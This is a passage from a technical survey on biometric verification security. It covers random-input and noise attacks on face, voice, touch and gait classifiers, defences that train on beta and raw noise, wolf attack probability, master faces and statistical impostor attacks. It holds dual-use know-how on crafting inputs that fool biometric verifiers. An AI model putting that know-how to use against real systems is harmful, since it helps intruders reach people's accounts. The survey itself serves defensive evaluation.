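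In the most recent evidence, *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) searched about two million training identities for people who also appear in IJB-C, a standard face recognition test. Using ArcFace, a modern network, it flagged 510 test subjects whose best match had a cosine similarity above 0.52. In 34.5% of these cases, the matching training image showed no discernible face, although only 3.3% of the training images lacked one. Thirty images, including blank crops, uniform colours and severe blurs, accounted for 184 flags.

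The cone bound for cosine matchers therefore doesn't apply to raw inputs. A random direction has practically no chance of producing a cosine above 0.5, but blank images repeatedly exceeded that level. Dai and colleagues compared up to eight images per subject and kept the highest score, so the test images that matched were probably poor ones. A template made from clear photographs should lie far from the unrecognizable cluster and not match noise. If someone enrols with a badly blurred photograph, the template may fall inside the cluster and match almost any noise image.

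Degrading a face image without destroying it mostly causes false rejections. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that, for three modern matchers, blurring the submitted photograph lowered its similarity to the right person but barely changed its similarity to other people. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), the highest false positive rates were a twentieth of the highest false negative rates, but low contrast or excessive brightness could produce many false positives. The images in both studies still contained faces, so they are only indirect evidence about noise.

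The choice of extractor also matters. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tested whether a classifier could determine if a photographed person was enrolled in a gallery. When the photographs were downsampled, accuracy fell to chance level (50%) with FaceNet embeddings, but fell much less with newer networks. Zhao and colleagues used FaceNet, so their RARs may not apply to current face systems, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the noise-image test on newer extractors.

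### Non-speech in voice embeddings

Voice networks do not reliably distinguish non-speech from speech. In *Magnitude-aware Probabilistic Speaker Embeddings*, Kuzmin, Fedorov and Sholokhov (2022) passed clean speech, noisy speech and non-speech recordings through three public extractors and compared the magnitudes (vector lengths) of the embeddings. Only one extractor's magnitudes gave even a weak indication of quality, and most cosine matchers discard the magnitude anyway.

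Kuzmin and colleagues then trained a network to give poor recordings embeddings with smaller magnitudes. This separated non-speech from clean speech more accurately, and they suggest using it as a second line of defence when a voice activity detector, the software that removes silence and noise, fails. *Adapting Speaker Embeddings for Speaker Diarisation* (2021) instead adds a "non-speech" class when training the extractor, which gives non-speech recordings their own cluster. The problem persists in recent systems, since *PadAug* (2025) describes silent segments as strongly affecting speaker verification. None of this work measures how often a verifier accepts random audio as a particular user.

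### What networks output for unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation for the clusters. Across eight data sets, network outputs tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The later layers of a network respond mainly to patterns that training inputs share. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. In an extractor, this would give every noise image nearly the same embedding. Deng and colleagues consider their cluster unrelated to shrinking embeddings, because they rescale all embeddings to the same length. However, embeddings dominated by the same constants would still point in nearly the same direction after rescaling.

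The constant that networks tend toward on unfamiliar inputs is often close to the best prediction they could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with the usual training loss, this is the share of each class in the training data. A verifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative samples would give unfamiliar inputs a confidence of about 0.5 in "accept", so small deviations would decide the outcome. With 99 negative samples for every positive one, the confidence would be about 0.01, so the verifier would reject them. Rocha and colleagues accept this tendency as an exception to their finding that networks diverge on distant inputs. They consider it more dangerous than divergence in one respect, because a plausible middling output arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.

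Experiments with pure noise also find that networks give nearly all of it the same label, but the classes' shares of the training data do not determine which label. In *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020), a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs labeled every random-noise image "cat", although its data set contains equal numbers of each. A ten-class network labeled nearly all of them "bird", and so did networks with other starting weights or another architecture. The constant for "bird" was not the largest, and the noise's own contribution to the score was not small, so Kang and colleagues' mechanism does not explain this case. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) similarly describes two networks that labeled all very noisy photographs "bottle", out of proportion to the bottles in their training data. A developer therefore cannot infer from the class balance whether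 a verifier will accept noise, but could probably find out by testing a few noise images per user.

### Face detection, alignment and quality checks

A complete face system would normally look for a face before extracting features. The attacker's chance per attempt is then

Pr[the image passes the checks] × Pr[the classifier accepts it, given that it passes],

which cannot exceed the first factor. If a detector found a face in one noise image in 10,000, the chance of success would be at most 0.0001, even against a user whose classifier accepted all noise. The RARs above describe a system without this protection.

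The protection depends on where the detector runs. If a phone finds and crops the face and sends a server only the 160-by-160-pixel crop, an attacker who bypasses the phone's software can submit noise instead, as in the experiment. A system that processes the whole image when it finds no face would be similarly exposed.

Detection also doesn't establish that a face is recognizable. Deng and colleagues point out that developers train detectors to find faces of any quality, so a detector may pass a heavily blurred face that lands in the unrecognizable cluster. They score each embedding by its distance from the centre of that cluster, 1 − cos(embedding, centre), and treat anything below 0.60 as a non-match. On one IJB-C test, this reduced the error rate by 58% at a false acceptance rate of 0.001%. The check needs no retraining and can run on the server, after extraction. It would probably stop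 noise images if they land in the same cluster, but Deng and colleagues did not test uniform noise.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) is an international standard for checking the quality of the image itself. It covers both enrolment photographs and images submitted for an immediate decision, and its computations include face detection, alignment and head pose. The open-source program OFIQ implements these measures and, according to *Face Image Quality Assessment*, its overall score predicts recognition performance. Requiring a minimum score at enrolment would help keep templates out of the unrecognizable cluster, and requiring one at login should exclude most noise, but neither check would stop an attacker who injects a clear picture of a face.

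## What enlarges the acceptance region, and training that shrinks it

Face detection and quality checks keep noise away from a classifier without changing what it would accept. A developer can also change the training so that the classifier itself rejects noise. Zhao and colleagues simulated users to find which properties of the training data enlarge the acceptance region, then added artificial negative samples to counteract them.

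### Simulated users with adjustable spread

The simulation had 50 users with 50 features each. Each feature had a population mean, typically near 0.5, and each user had a personal mean around it. A user's samples followed a normal distribution around that personal mean, with a standard deviation that the researchers controlled. They trained the same four kinds of classifier as before, kept the threshold at 0.5 and ran every experiment 50 times.

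In one experiment, a single user's standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.35 while everyone else's stayed at 0.2. That user's AR approached 1 with all four classifiers, although the user's FPR and FRR rose only slightly. The averages over all 50 users barely changed, so a developer who looked only at them would not have noticed that almost any random vector could open that user's account.

Another experiment fixed one user's standard deviation at 0.2 and varied everyone else's. When the others varied less than the user, the user's AR was high even though the FPR and FRR were minimal. The user's AR fell as the others became more variable. But more variable people are harder to tell apart, so the system's average FPR, FRR and AR all rose, and the average AR stayed close to or below the FPR.

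A simplified version of the simulation shows why spread matters. Suppose that every feature has a mean of 0.5 for everyone, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the target user and 0.2 for everyone else. Then only a sample's distance from the centre of the cube helps to identify its source. Summed over 50 features, the squared distance averages 4.5 for the target user (50 × 0.3²) and 2.0 for other people (50 × 0.2²). The best possible classifier accepts every sample with a squared distance above about 2.92, which gives an FPR of about 2% and an FRR of about 3%. Uniform random vectors have a variance of 1/12 per feature, so their squared distance averages about 4.2, and this classifier accepts about 99% of them.

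If we swap the two standard deviations, the best classifier accepts everything *below* 2.92. Its FPR is about 3%, its FRR about 2% and its AR about 1%. Both classifiers are optimal on samples from people, so better training on the same data would not have reduced the first classifier's AR.

A linear SVM has a flat boundary, so it cannot classify samples by their distance from the centre, but its AR also rose in the simulation. Perhaps training moves the boundary towards the tightly clustered impostors so that fewer of the user's scattered samples are rejected, which leaves more of the cube on the accepting side.

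### What the simulations establish about cause

The simulations changed one quantity and held the others fixed, so they show that a user's spread relative to other people's can cause a large AR in four very different algorithms. It is much less clear that spread caused the large ARs in the real systems. Zhao and colleagues did not compare AR with individual users' spread in the real data, and the face results fit this explanation poorly. Other people's photographs span more of a typical feature's range than the target user's do, which should favour a small AR, yet the face random forest has the largest AR of all 16 systems.

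The simulated features are also independent and normally distributed, unlike real ones. The simulation is less realistic still at the top of the range, where a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35 put about 15% of values outside the interval from 0 to 1 before rescaling. The project's code page, *Acceptance Region*, lists the synthetic part as "coming soon", so anyone repeating the simulation would have to rebuild it from the paper's description.

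If the effect carries over to real systems, enrolment involves a trade-off. Photographs taken in varied lighting help the verifier recognize the user later, but they also increase the user's spread. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker who can influence the training data could exploit this by making the user's samples more varied.

When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of simulated users from 25 to 150, keeping the numbers of negative and positive samples equal, the FPR rose slightly and the AR fell slightly. This is roughly what one would expect, because new people from the same population hardly change the spread of the negative class. Going from 24 to 149 other people raises the variance between people from about 96% to 99% of its full value. A developer who wants a more varied negative class therefore has to add something other than ordinary users.

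### Adding beta noise to the negative class

Zhao and colleagues add noise, which they draw separately for each target user:

1. For each feature, compute the mean μ of the user's samples.
2. Set α = |0.5 − μ| + 0.5 and β = 0.5.
3. Draw a number x from the beta distribution with these parameters. Use x if μ is below 0.5 and 1 − x otherwise.
4. Do this for every feature to get one noise vector, and repeat until there are as many noise vectors as samples from the user.
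5. Label the noise vectors negative and train as usual.

A third of the training set then comes from the user, a third from other people and a third from the noise.

The beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1). For a feature with a mean of 0.2, α is 0.8, so the density is proportional to x^(−0.2) × (1 − x)^(−0.5), which is lowest near 0.29 and rises steeply towards 1. About 28% of draws exceed 0.9, compared with 10% for uniform noise, and about 14% fall between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 20%. The distribution for a feature with a mean of 0.8 is the mirror image.

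In their conference talk, Zhao and colleagues explain that this beta-distributed noise favours values far from the user's, which should limit its effect on the error rates. This preference is mild, though, and may not matter much, because with dozens or hundreds of features even a uniformly random vector would almost never resemble the user in all of them. Zhao and colleagues did not report a comparison with uniform noise, so it is unclear how much the beta distribution contributes.

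### Finding where the user's samples are dense

Statisticians use a similar method to find where an unknown density is high. They train a classifier to distinguish the data from artificial noise of known density, and the classifier's score estimates the ratio of the two densities.

Let p₊ be the density of the target user's samples, p₋ that of other people's and q that of the noise. With equal shares of all three, unlimited data and a flexible enough algorithm, the score for "accept" tends to

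p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x) + q(x)).

At a threshold of 1/2, the classifier accepts x only if p₊(x) is at least p₋(x) + q(x). Without the noise term q(x), the score is p₊/(p₊ + p₋). In the empty part of the cube this is practically 0/0, so the training data don't determine the label. If the noise has positive density everywhere, the classifier rejects inputs there.

Suppose that the user's standard deviation on the earlier feature, with a mean of 0.2, is 0.05 and that no one else's samples fall nearby. The user's density exceeds the noise density between about 0.09 and 0.31. The classifier accepts that interval, which gives an AR of 0.22, and rejects about 3% of the user's own samples. Without noise, it could accept almost the whole range without making more errors. The AR is still sizeable with one feature, but each additional feature gives a random vector another chance to differ from the user.

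Real classifiers train on far too few noise vectors to trace the acceptance region in detail. An average face classifier trains on about 313 of them in 512 dimensions, so most of the cube remains empty. Whether the classifier also rejects the space between these vectors depends on how the algorithm generalizes, which can only be determined by experiment.

### Results with beta noise

The table gives AR and FPR at the threshold closest to the EER, without and with beta noise in training. Bold marks the two systems whose AR is still higher than their FPR.

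| System | AR before | AR after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait, linear SVM | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Gait, radial SVM | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Gait, random forest | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gait, neural network | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.215 | 0.170 |
| Touch, linear SVM | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.340 |
| Touch, radial SVM | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Touch, random forest | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
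| Touch, neural network | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Face, linear SVM | 0.15 | **0.11** | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Face, radial SVM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Face, random forest | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Face, neural network | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| Voice, linear SVM | 0.08 | **0.06** | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Voice, radial SVM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Voice, random forest | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
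| Voice, neural network | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.115 | 0.090 |

AR fell in 14 of the 16 systems, and the other two already had ARs of 0.01 or less. The face random forest went from accepting 78% of random vectors to almost none, while its FPR stayed at 0.03. This is strong evidence that its large AR came from a lack of negative examples in training rather than from anything it needed to recognize people.

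The defence usually had little effect on accuracy. The FPR stayed the same in ten systems, fell in three and rose in three, with the largest increase (0.05) in the touch neural network. All three improvements were in neural networks, which may simply have benefited from more training data. Adding noise also reduces the user's share of the training set from a half to a third, which by itself makes a classifier more likely to reject. Comparing the systems at their EERs removes most of that effect, because the threshold moves to compensate.

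Zhao and colleagues write that AR is below the FPR in every configuration after the defence, but they give the number as 15 of 16 in their introduction, and their results support only 14. The two exceptions are the linear SVM for faces, with an AR of 0.11 and an FPR of 0.065, and the linear SVM for voices, with an AR of 0.06 and an FPR of 0.03. If every face user had the average AR of 0.11, the chance that at least one of five random vectors is accepted would be 44%, compared with 56% before the defence.

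Two properties of flat boundaries may explain these failures. First, a flat boundary cannot separate two classes that share a centre and differ only in spread, and the beta noise has nearly the same centre as the user's data for features with a mean close to 0.5. Second, a flat boundary can separate a small training set in many dimensions without capturing anything general about it. An average voice training set has about 850 vectors with 1,024 features each, and a flat boundary can separate them under any labelling unless they lie in some special arrangement. The SVM can therefore reject all of its training noise and still accept new noise. The touch SVM had roughly 2,600 noise vectors for only 27 features, and its AR fell to 0.01. More noise might help the other two SVMs, and it is very easy to generate.

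Beta noise failed to protect two of the voice random forest's users, even though that system's average AR rounds to 0.00. If one of them still had an AR of 0.3, an attacker would have an 83% chance of getting in within five attempts. A developer therefore has to repeat the per-user test after applying the defence, because the average doesn't show whether individual users are still vulnerable.

### Adding features of raw noise

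Beta noise protects much less against random images and swipes, because their features fill so little of the cube that the noise will almost certainly miss them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also generated random raw inputs, extracted their features and labeled them negative. Samples from the target user, samples from other people, beta noise and raw noise each made up a quarter of the training set.

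| System | RAR, no defence | RAR, beta noise | RAR, both kinds of noise | FPR, no defence | FPR, both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, linear SVM | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.325 | 0.345 |
| Touch, radial SVM | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Touch, random forest | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.215 |
| Touch, neural network | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.325 | 0.38 |
| Face, linear SVM | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
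| Face, radial SVM | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Face, random forest | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Face, neural network | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.07 |

Beta noise alone made a large difference only to the touch random forest. Adding the raw noise brought RAR to 0.03 or less in all eight systems, and to 0.00 in six of them. The face linear SVM had the largest relative increase in FPR, which rose by half.

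Garcia and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar countermeasure for face systems, training on images with randomly altered pixels. Beta noise is more practical because it works on any list of features, whatever the trait. Raw noise needs a generator for each kind of input, and someone has to decide what a random swipe or recording looks like.

### Repetitions on gait and touch data

Two studies from 2022 tested random vectors on other data and tried using generative adversarial networks (GANs) to produce training samples. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial samples, and a discriminator, which classifies samples as real or artificial. Training the two against each other makes the artificial samples increasingly realistic.

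*iCTGAN* tests random vectors against ordinary systems and systems trained with beta noise, using three data sets of accelerometer gait recordings. It also proposes an alternative system that uses a GAN designed for tabular data.

The touch study, *GANTouch*, compares random vectors directly with other people's samples. It used swipes from 117 people, joined every five consecutive swipes into one input of 235 numbers, and kept the most informative of those numbers for each user. The classifiers were an SVM, a random forest, a neural network and extreme gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. For each user, one GAN generated extra samples resembling the user's and another generated extra impostor samples.

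| Input | Share accepted, ordinary training | Share accepted, with GAN samples |
|---|---|---|
| Other people in the same data set | 7–12% | 7–12% |
| Uniformly random vectors | 9–27% | 4–23% |

Each range covers the four classifiers, and the first row gives a single range for both kinds of training. The abstract of *GANTouch* also reports averages of 21.5% and 12.5% for random vectors, described as increases in the false acceptance rate. An increase of 21.5 points is impossible with these ranges, so the figures are presumably the rates themselves. If so, ordinary classifiers accepted random vectors considerably more often than human impostors, which confirms the main finding of Zhao and colleagues for touch with new data and some different algorithms. The gradient-boosting classifiers did very well against ordinary impostors but poorly against random vectors, so the FPR was again a bad guide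 to choosing an algorithm.

This study trained its ordinary classifiers with all the other users' samples as negatives, and added artificial samples on the user's side to balance the classes. Random vectors still succeeded up to 27% of the time. The larger supply of real negatives did not remove the problem, though oversampling the user's side may have offset some of the benefit.

Training with generated samples left a larger AR than training with beta noise did in the original touch systems, where the AR was 0.03 or less. The data, features and classifiers all differ, so the two defences cannot be compared fairly from these results. There is still a reason to expect beta noise to leave a smaller AR. A well-trained GAN produces samples that resemble real impostors, so they fall mostly where the training set already has negative samples. Beta noise does not resemble real samples, so it can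 fill space that they never reach.

### Whether the protection extends to other inputs

A low AR after training on noise may mean that the classifier now rejects everything unlike the user, or only that it recognizes this type of noise. In the second case, an attacker might still succeed by using another type.

The RAR results with raw noise cannot distinguish between these explanations because the same procedure generated the training and test noise. The features of the face noise images are so alike that a few hundred examples are probably enough to label the whole cluster. An attacker could instead send plain colours, smooth gradients or drawings, whose features may lie outside that cluster, but nobody seems to have tested this.

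The AR results are somewhat better evidence, because Zhao and colleagues trained on beta noise and tested on uniform noise. For a feature where the user's mean is 0.2, the squared distance from that mean averages 0.28 for beta noise and 0.17 for uniform noise. The test vectors were therefore closer to the user than the training noise was, which makes them slightly harder to reject. But features vary independently of each other in both kinds of noise, unlike in real inputs.

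In the same experiments, the touch linear SVM trained on beta noise accepted 1% of uniform vectors but 44% of random swipes, the clearest evidence that protection can fail to carry over to other inputs. The SVM's FPR of about 0.34 understates the success of random swipes, and attackers who know population statistics can do better than uniform noise. Both points limit Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that one can safely use the FPR as the baseline chance of finding an accepted input once AR is below the FPR.

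In *GANTouch*, ordinary classifiers accepted people from three other touch data sets noticeably more often than people from the data set used for training. Classifiers trained with GAN samples accepted these outsiders much less often, although neither GAN was trained on their data. Realistic samples may therefore help most against unfamiliar people, while noise may help most against unrealistic inputs. The two can be used together, but neither study reports a classifier trained on both.

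Developers could also consider the standard defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. These defences are designed to keep a classifier's answer constant within a small ball around each input. A random vector is far from every real sample, and Zhao and colleagues consider it unclear whether such defences would help. A classifier could give the same wrong answer throughout a ball in the empty part of the cube and still count as perfectly robust there.

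Noise in the training set also needs protection from tampering, because an attacker who relabeled the beta noise as positive would teach the classifier to accept nearly the entire cube.

### One-class classifiers

A one-class classifier trains only on the target user's samples, so it needs no artificial negatives and has no boundary between the user and other people that could extend far into empty space. Zhao and colleagues expect such a classifier to have a small acceptance region but did not test one.

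One-class classifiers are probably less accurate than two-class ones. According to *GANTouch*, earlier touch studies got lower error rates from classifiers trained on both the user and other people. A one-class method can use only p₊, so it accepts an impostor whose samples fall where the user's are dense, even if other people's samples are denser there. A two-class method trained with noise compares p₊ with p₋ + q. It acts like a one-class classifier where nobody's samples fall and like an ordinary two-class classifier where people's samples overlap. If it generalizes well, it should get most of the benefit of both, which may be why noise reduced AR so much while raising the error rates so little.

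### Newer defences

Later proposals mostly address attackers who use more information than the random-input attacker has. Habib and coauthors try to detect the attack rather than shrink the acceptance region. Their mechanism distinguishes statistical attacks, which use knowledge about the population, from the false rejections that any biometric system produces. It detected 94% of the tested attacks on average and mistook 3% of false rejections for attacks. Uniform noise looks less like a person than those attacks do, so it may be easier to detect. But a mechanism that examines rejected attempts would come too late for a user whose AR is 0.78, because the attacker usually gets in before any attempt is rejected.

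*Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) suggests combining readings from a phone, a watch and a ring, which would require everyone to own several devices. It leaves retraining on generated data for future work.

*Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) uses a selector that decides, for each input, which groups of features a mouse-movement verifier should rely on. Its test inputs are optimized attacks with some Gaussian noise added, because a person cannot reproduce a calculated mouse movement exactly. These tests measure resistance to deliberate imitation, and a verifier could pass them and still have a large AR. A developer who adopts one of these defences would therefore still need to submit random vectors to each user's classifier.

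## Attackers who do better than random, and what the error rates leave out

A verifier can reject noise and still accept inputs that a better-informed attacker would try. In *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues tested a verifier that recognizes people by the way they pick up a phone. It accepted 0.0% of random vectors, even though the researchers drew them from each user's own range of feature values, but it accepted 4.73% of other people's samples. A verifier that fails a random-input test lets in attackers who know nothing about biometrics, but passing the test is not enough. People's samples fill almost none of the feature space, so uniform noise practically never lands among them.

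### The best single input

FPR and AR are both averages over inputs, whereas an attacker who can choose an input wants the best one. Une, Otsuka and Imai proposed a measure for this attacker, the wolf attack probability (WAP). Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, define it as

WAP = max over inputs w of the average over users u of Pr[u's verifier accepts w].

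A *wolf* is an input with a higher-than-average chance of acceptance. It can be a sample from a person, an artefact or synthetic data. The attacker in this model knows the system's algorithms completely but knows nothing about the victim's biometric.

The table shows a system with five enrolled users. The inputs are samples from four people who are not enrolled, four random vectors, and one vector that an attacker designed.

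| Input | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | accept | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| Person B | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Person C | – | – | accept | – | – | 0.2 |
| Person D | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Noise 1 | – | accept | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| Noise 2 | – | accept | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| Noise 3 | – | accept | – | – | accept | 0.4 |
| Noise 4 | – | accept | – | – | – | 0.2 |
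| Designed vector | accept | accept | accept | – | – | 0.6 |

The FPR is 0.10, the average of the last column over the people. The average AR, estimated from the four noise vectors, is 0.25. If the attacker has no other inputs, the WAP is the largest number in the column, 0.6. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so neither FPR nor AR can exceed the WAP when all three refer to the same users. The same argument works for the whole unit cube, with integrals in place of the sums.

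If the impostors are also enrolled users, the FPR leaves out each person's comparison with their own template, while the WAP includes it. Inuma and colleagues show that the inequality still holds if FPR ≤ 1 − FRR, meaning that the system accepts people as themselves at least as often as it accepts them as somebody else.

There is no inequality in the other direction. If we added a million noise vectors that every user's verifier rejected, AR would fall almost to zero and the WAP would still be 0.6.

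The WAP can also hide a vulnerable user, because it averages over users. User 2's verifier accepts all four noise vectors, but in a system with 1,000 users, one such user would add only 0.001 to any input's share. A low WAP therefore cannot replace a separate AR test for each user. In small groups, the estimated WAP also cannot be very low, because a sample from an enrolled user normally matches at least that user. With 30 users, as in the gait data of Zhao and colleagues, it cannot be much below 1/30, or 3.3%.

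### Searching for wolves

Researchers can't try every input, so they search for good ones, and the match rate of the best input they find is a lower limit on the WAP. Gernot and Lacharme (2021), in *Biometric Masterkeys*, searched for a single feature vector that matches as many people as possible. They used fingerprints from 100 people and a scheme that combines each person's features with a user-specific seed to produce a 128-bit template. They assumed the attacker had stolen both the templates and the seeds. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

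| FMR at the chosen threshold | Share of users matched by the best vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 64% | 5 |
| 4.4% | 42% | 10 |
| 1% | 23% | 23 |
| 0.5% | 19% | 38 |
| 0.1% | 11% | 110 |

A stricter threshold reduces this attacker's success, but much less than it reduces the FMR. From the first row to the last, the FMR falls by a factor of about 130, while the best vector's share falls by a factor of about six. These figures come from the same templates that guided the search, so the vector would probably match fewer people outside the stolen database.

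In another experiment, Gernot and Lacharme fixed a vector in advance and chose the users' seeds so that it matched every user, with no significant loss of accuracy in ordinary use. An insider who controls enrolment could create such a backdoor, and a tester who measured only error rates would miss it.

Inuma and colleagues propose to remove wolves by giving each input its own threshold. For example, two inputs' distances from people's templates might follow normal distributions with the same mean, 0.50, but standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. With a fixed threshold of 0.40, the first input would match 0.04% of templates and the second 2.3%. Setting each threshold 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.407 and 0.345, would give both inputs a 0.1% chance of matching a template. If the designer knew these distributions exactly, every input would have the same chance and the WAP would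 equal the average acceptance rate. In practice the designer has to estimate them, and an attacker with better estimates could look for inputs where the designer's are wrong. Inuma and colleagues make this criticism of Daugman's rescaled iris scores, which treat every compared bit as equally informative.

### Attacks based on population statistics

An attacker without a stolen database can still learn what people's samples look like from public data. The touch study *GANTouch* tested this kind of population attack by taking the mean and standard deviation of each feature from three other touch data sets and generating 10,000 vectors per user around those means. Ordinary classifiers accepted between 24% and 34% of these vectors, depending on the algorithm, compared with 7–12% of samples from other people. Training with GAN-generated samples reduced the acceptance rate for the attack to 9–20%.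 With or without this training, the population attack was more successful on average than random vectors.

The comparison doesn't isolate how much knowing the population helps an attacker, because the attack spread its vectors much more widely than real samples. If the stated spread of 3 is a standard deviation, about three-quarters of the generated values lay more than one population standard deviation from the mean, compared with about a third in normally distributed data. Some of the accepted vectors may therefore have come from regions without real samples, as with uniform noise.

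In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*, Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) measured how many users an attacker can impersonate within a given number of attempts. They tested touch, keystrokes, mouse movements, gait and voice, each with four kinds of classifier. For each trait, they gave the attacker the samples of half the people, attacked the classifiers of the other half, and then swapped the halves. The attacker looks for regions where different people's samples overlap, because a vector from such a region resembles several people.

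On average over the 20 combinations, the attack succeeded against 37% of users on the first attempt, 67% within five attempts and 77% within ten. The best of three earlier methods reached 19%, 49% and 60%. The table gives the results for support vector machines (SVMs). Its last column shows the predicted success rate within five attempts if each were independent and had a chance of success equal to the EER.

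| Trait | Average EER | First attempt | Within five attempts | Predicted from EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 0.23 | 43% | 92% | 73% |
| Keystrokes | 0.07 | 14% | 52% | 30% |
| Mouse | 0.29 | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Gait | 0.11 | 31% | 61% | 44% |
| Voice | 0.03 | 9% | 30% | 14% |

The attack succeeded more often than predicted for every trait. The comparison is approximate, since the classifiers may not have operated exactly at the EER. All users in the same half faced the same first input, so the first-attempt column also gives a lower limit on the WAP, averaged over the two halves. For mouse movements, a single input impersonated 92% of users.

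The average of everyone's samples is often not an attacker's best guess. Two of the earlier methods start with it, and their first attempts against SVMs never did better than the overlap attack's. If people's samples form several clusters, the average may fall between them and resemble nobody's. When Gupta and colleagues submitted the average face vector of their 86 users, none of the users' verifiers accepted it.

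Their face verifier also shows that realistic inputs don't always do better than random ones. It accepted 0.44% of other people's samples but 20.93% of random vectors drawn from the user's own feature ranges. The second figure is not an AR, because an attacker who has never seen the user's samples would not know those ranges. It still casts some doubt on whether one-class classifiers are safe against random inputs, since this verifier learned only from the target user's samples. Random vectors within the user's ranges are far more likely to resemble the user than those elsewhere in the cube, but 20.93% is still much higher than one would want.

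### Master faces

Feature vectors from population statistics are useful only to attackers who can submit features. Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face Recognition*, produced realistic pictures of artificial "master faces" that match many people. They used a face generator and searched for faces that one face recognition system rated as similar to as many photographs in a public collection as possible. The search took less than a day on an ordinary PC. The attack did better than ordinary impostors in only four of 16 tests across different recognition systems and photo collections. Where it worked, the master faces matched between 6% and 35% of enrolled people.

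In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues tested more systems and counted how often a master face found using one system also worked against another. The table covers master faces made with one recognition system and one photo collection.

| Target system compared with the one used in the search | Same photo collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
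| Same design, same training data | 9 of 12 | 7 of 24 |
| Same design, different training data | 0 of 8 | 1 of 16 |
| Different design, same training data | 6 of 16 | 3 of 32 |
| Different design, different training data | 2 of 24 | 1 of 48 |

A master face transferred better to a system with the same training data than to one with the same design. An attacker who knows neither the target system nor its users is therefore unlikely to succeed with this method. The exact counts are uncertain, because the same paper's individual results imply about 8 of 10 for the top left cell and 3 of 30 for the bottom right. Those results still show the same decline.

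An attack counted as a success here if the master face matched more people than ordinary impostors did, even slightly. In one case it matched 2.4% of people, compared with a normal FMR of 2.3%, but the strongest results showed much larger differences, such as 34.7% compared with 3.3%. The normal FMRs ranged from 0.3% to 14.3%, which is lenient for a security system. Nguyen and colleagues did not report results at much stricter thresholds. The attack should be weaker there, although the fingerprint search suggests that the best input's success falls more slowly than the FMR.

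They attribute master faces to dense areas of the feature space, where a single point lies close to many people's templates. All eight of their main master faces were male, and the two photo collections they searched with were less than a quarter female. When they searched with only women's photographs, the master faces were female.

Unlike noise vectors, master faces can also work through a camera. They generally still matched several people when printed on paper or displayed on a laptop. The tested systems had no software for detecting printed or on-screen faces, so this experiment does not measure the risk to systems that have it.

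### What an average leaves out

An average can hide the few users who are vulnerable, as it did for the voice random forest of Zhao and colleagues. Reporting the spread between users helps a little. For keystrokes, Habib and colleagues report an average EER of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Those figures could mean that a third of the users have an EER of 0.21 and the rest have an EER of zero.

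The face result of Gupta and colleagues may reflect a similar division among users. Their figure of 20.93% matches 18 out of 86 users, the rate we would see if 18 verifiers accepted every random vector and the other 68 accepted none. This is plausible because random vectors from the same high-dimensional box all lie at nearly the same distance from the user's samples. We cannot confirm it without results for individual users.

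The EER is also limited because it describes only one threshold, which a deployed system may not use. Take two systems whose impostor scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first, genuine users' scores have a mean of 4.94 and a standard deviation of 2. In the second, the mean is 2.47 and the standard deviation 0.5. Both have an EER of 5%. An FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, at which the first system rejects 18% of genuine attempts and the second rejects 89%. The operator of the second system would probably have to accept a much higher FPR.

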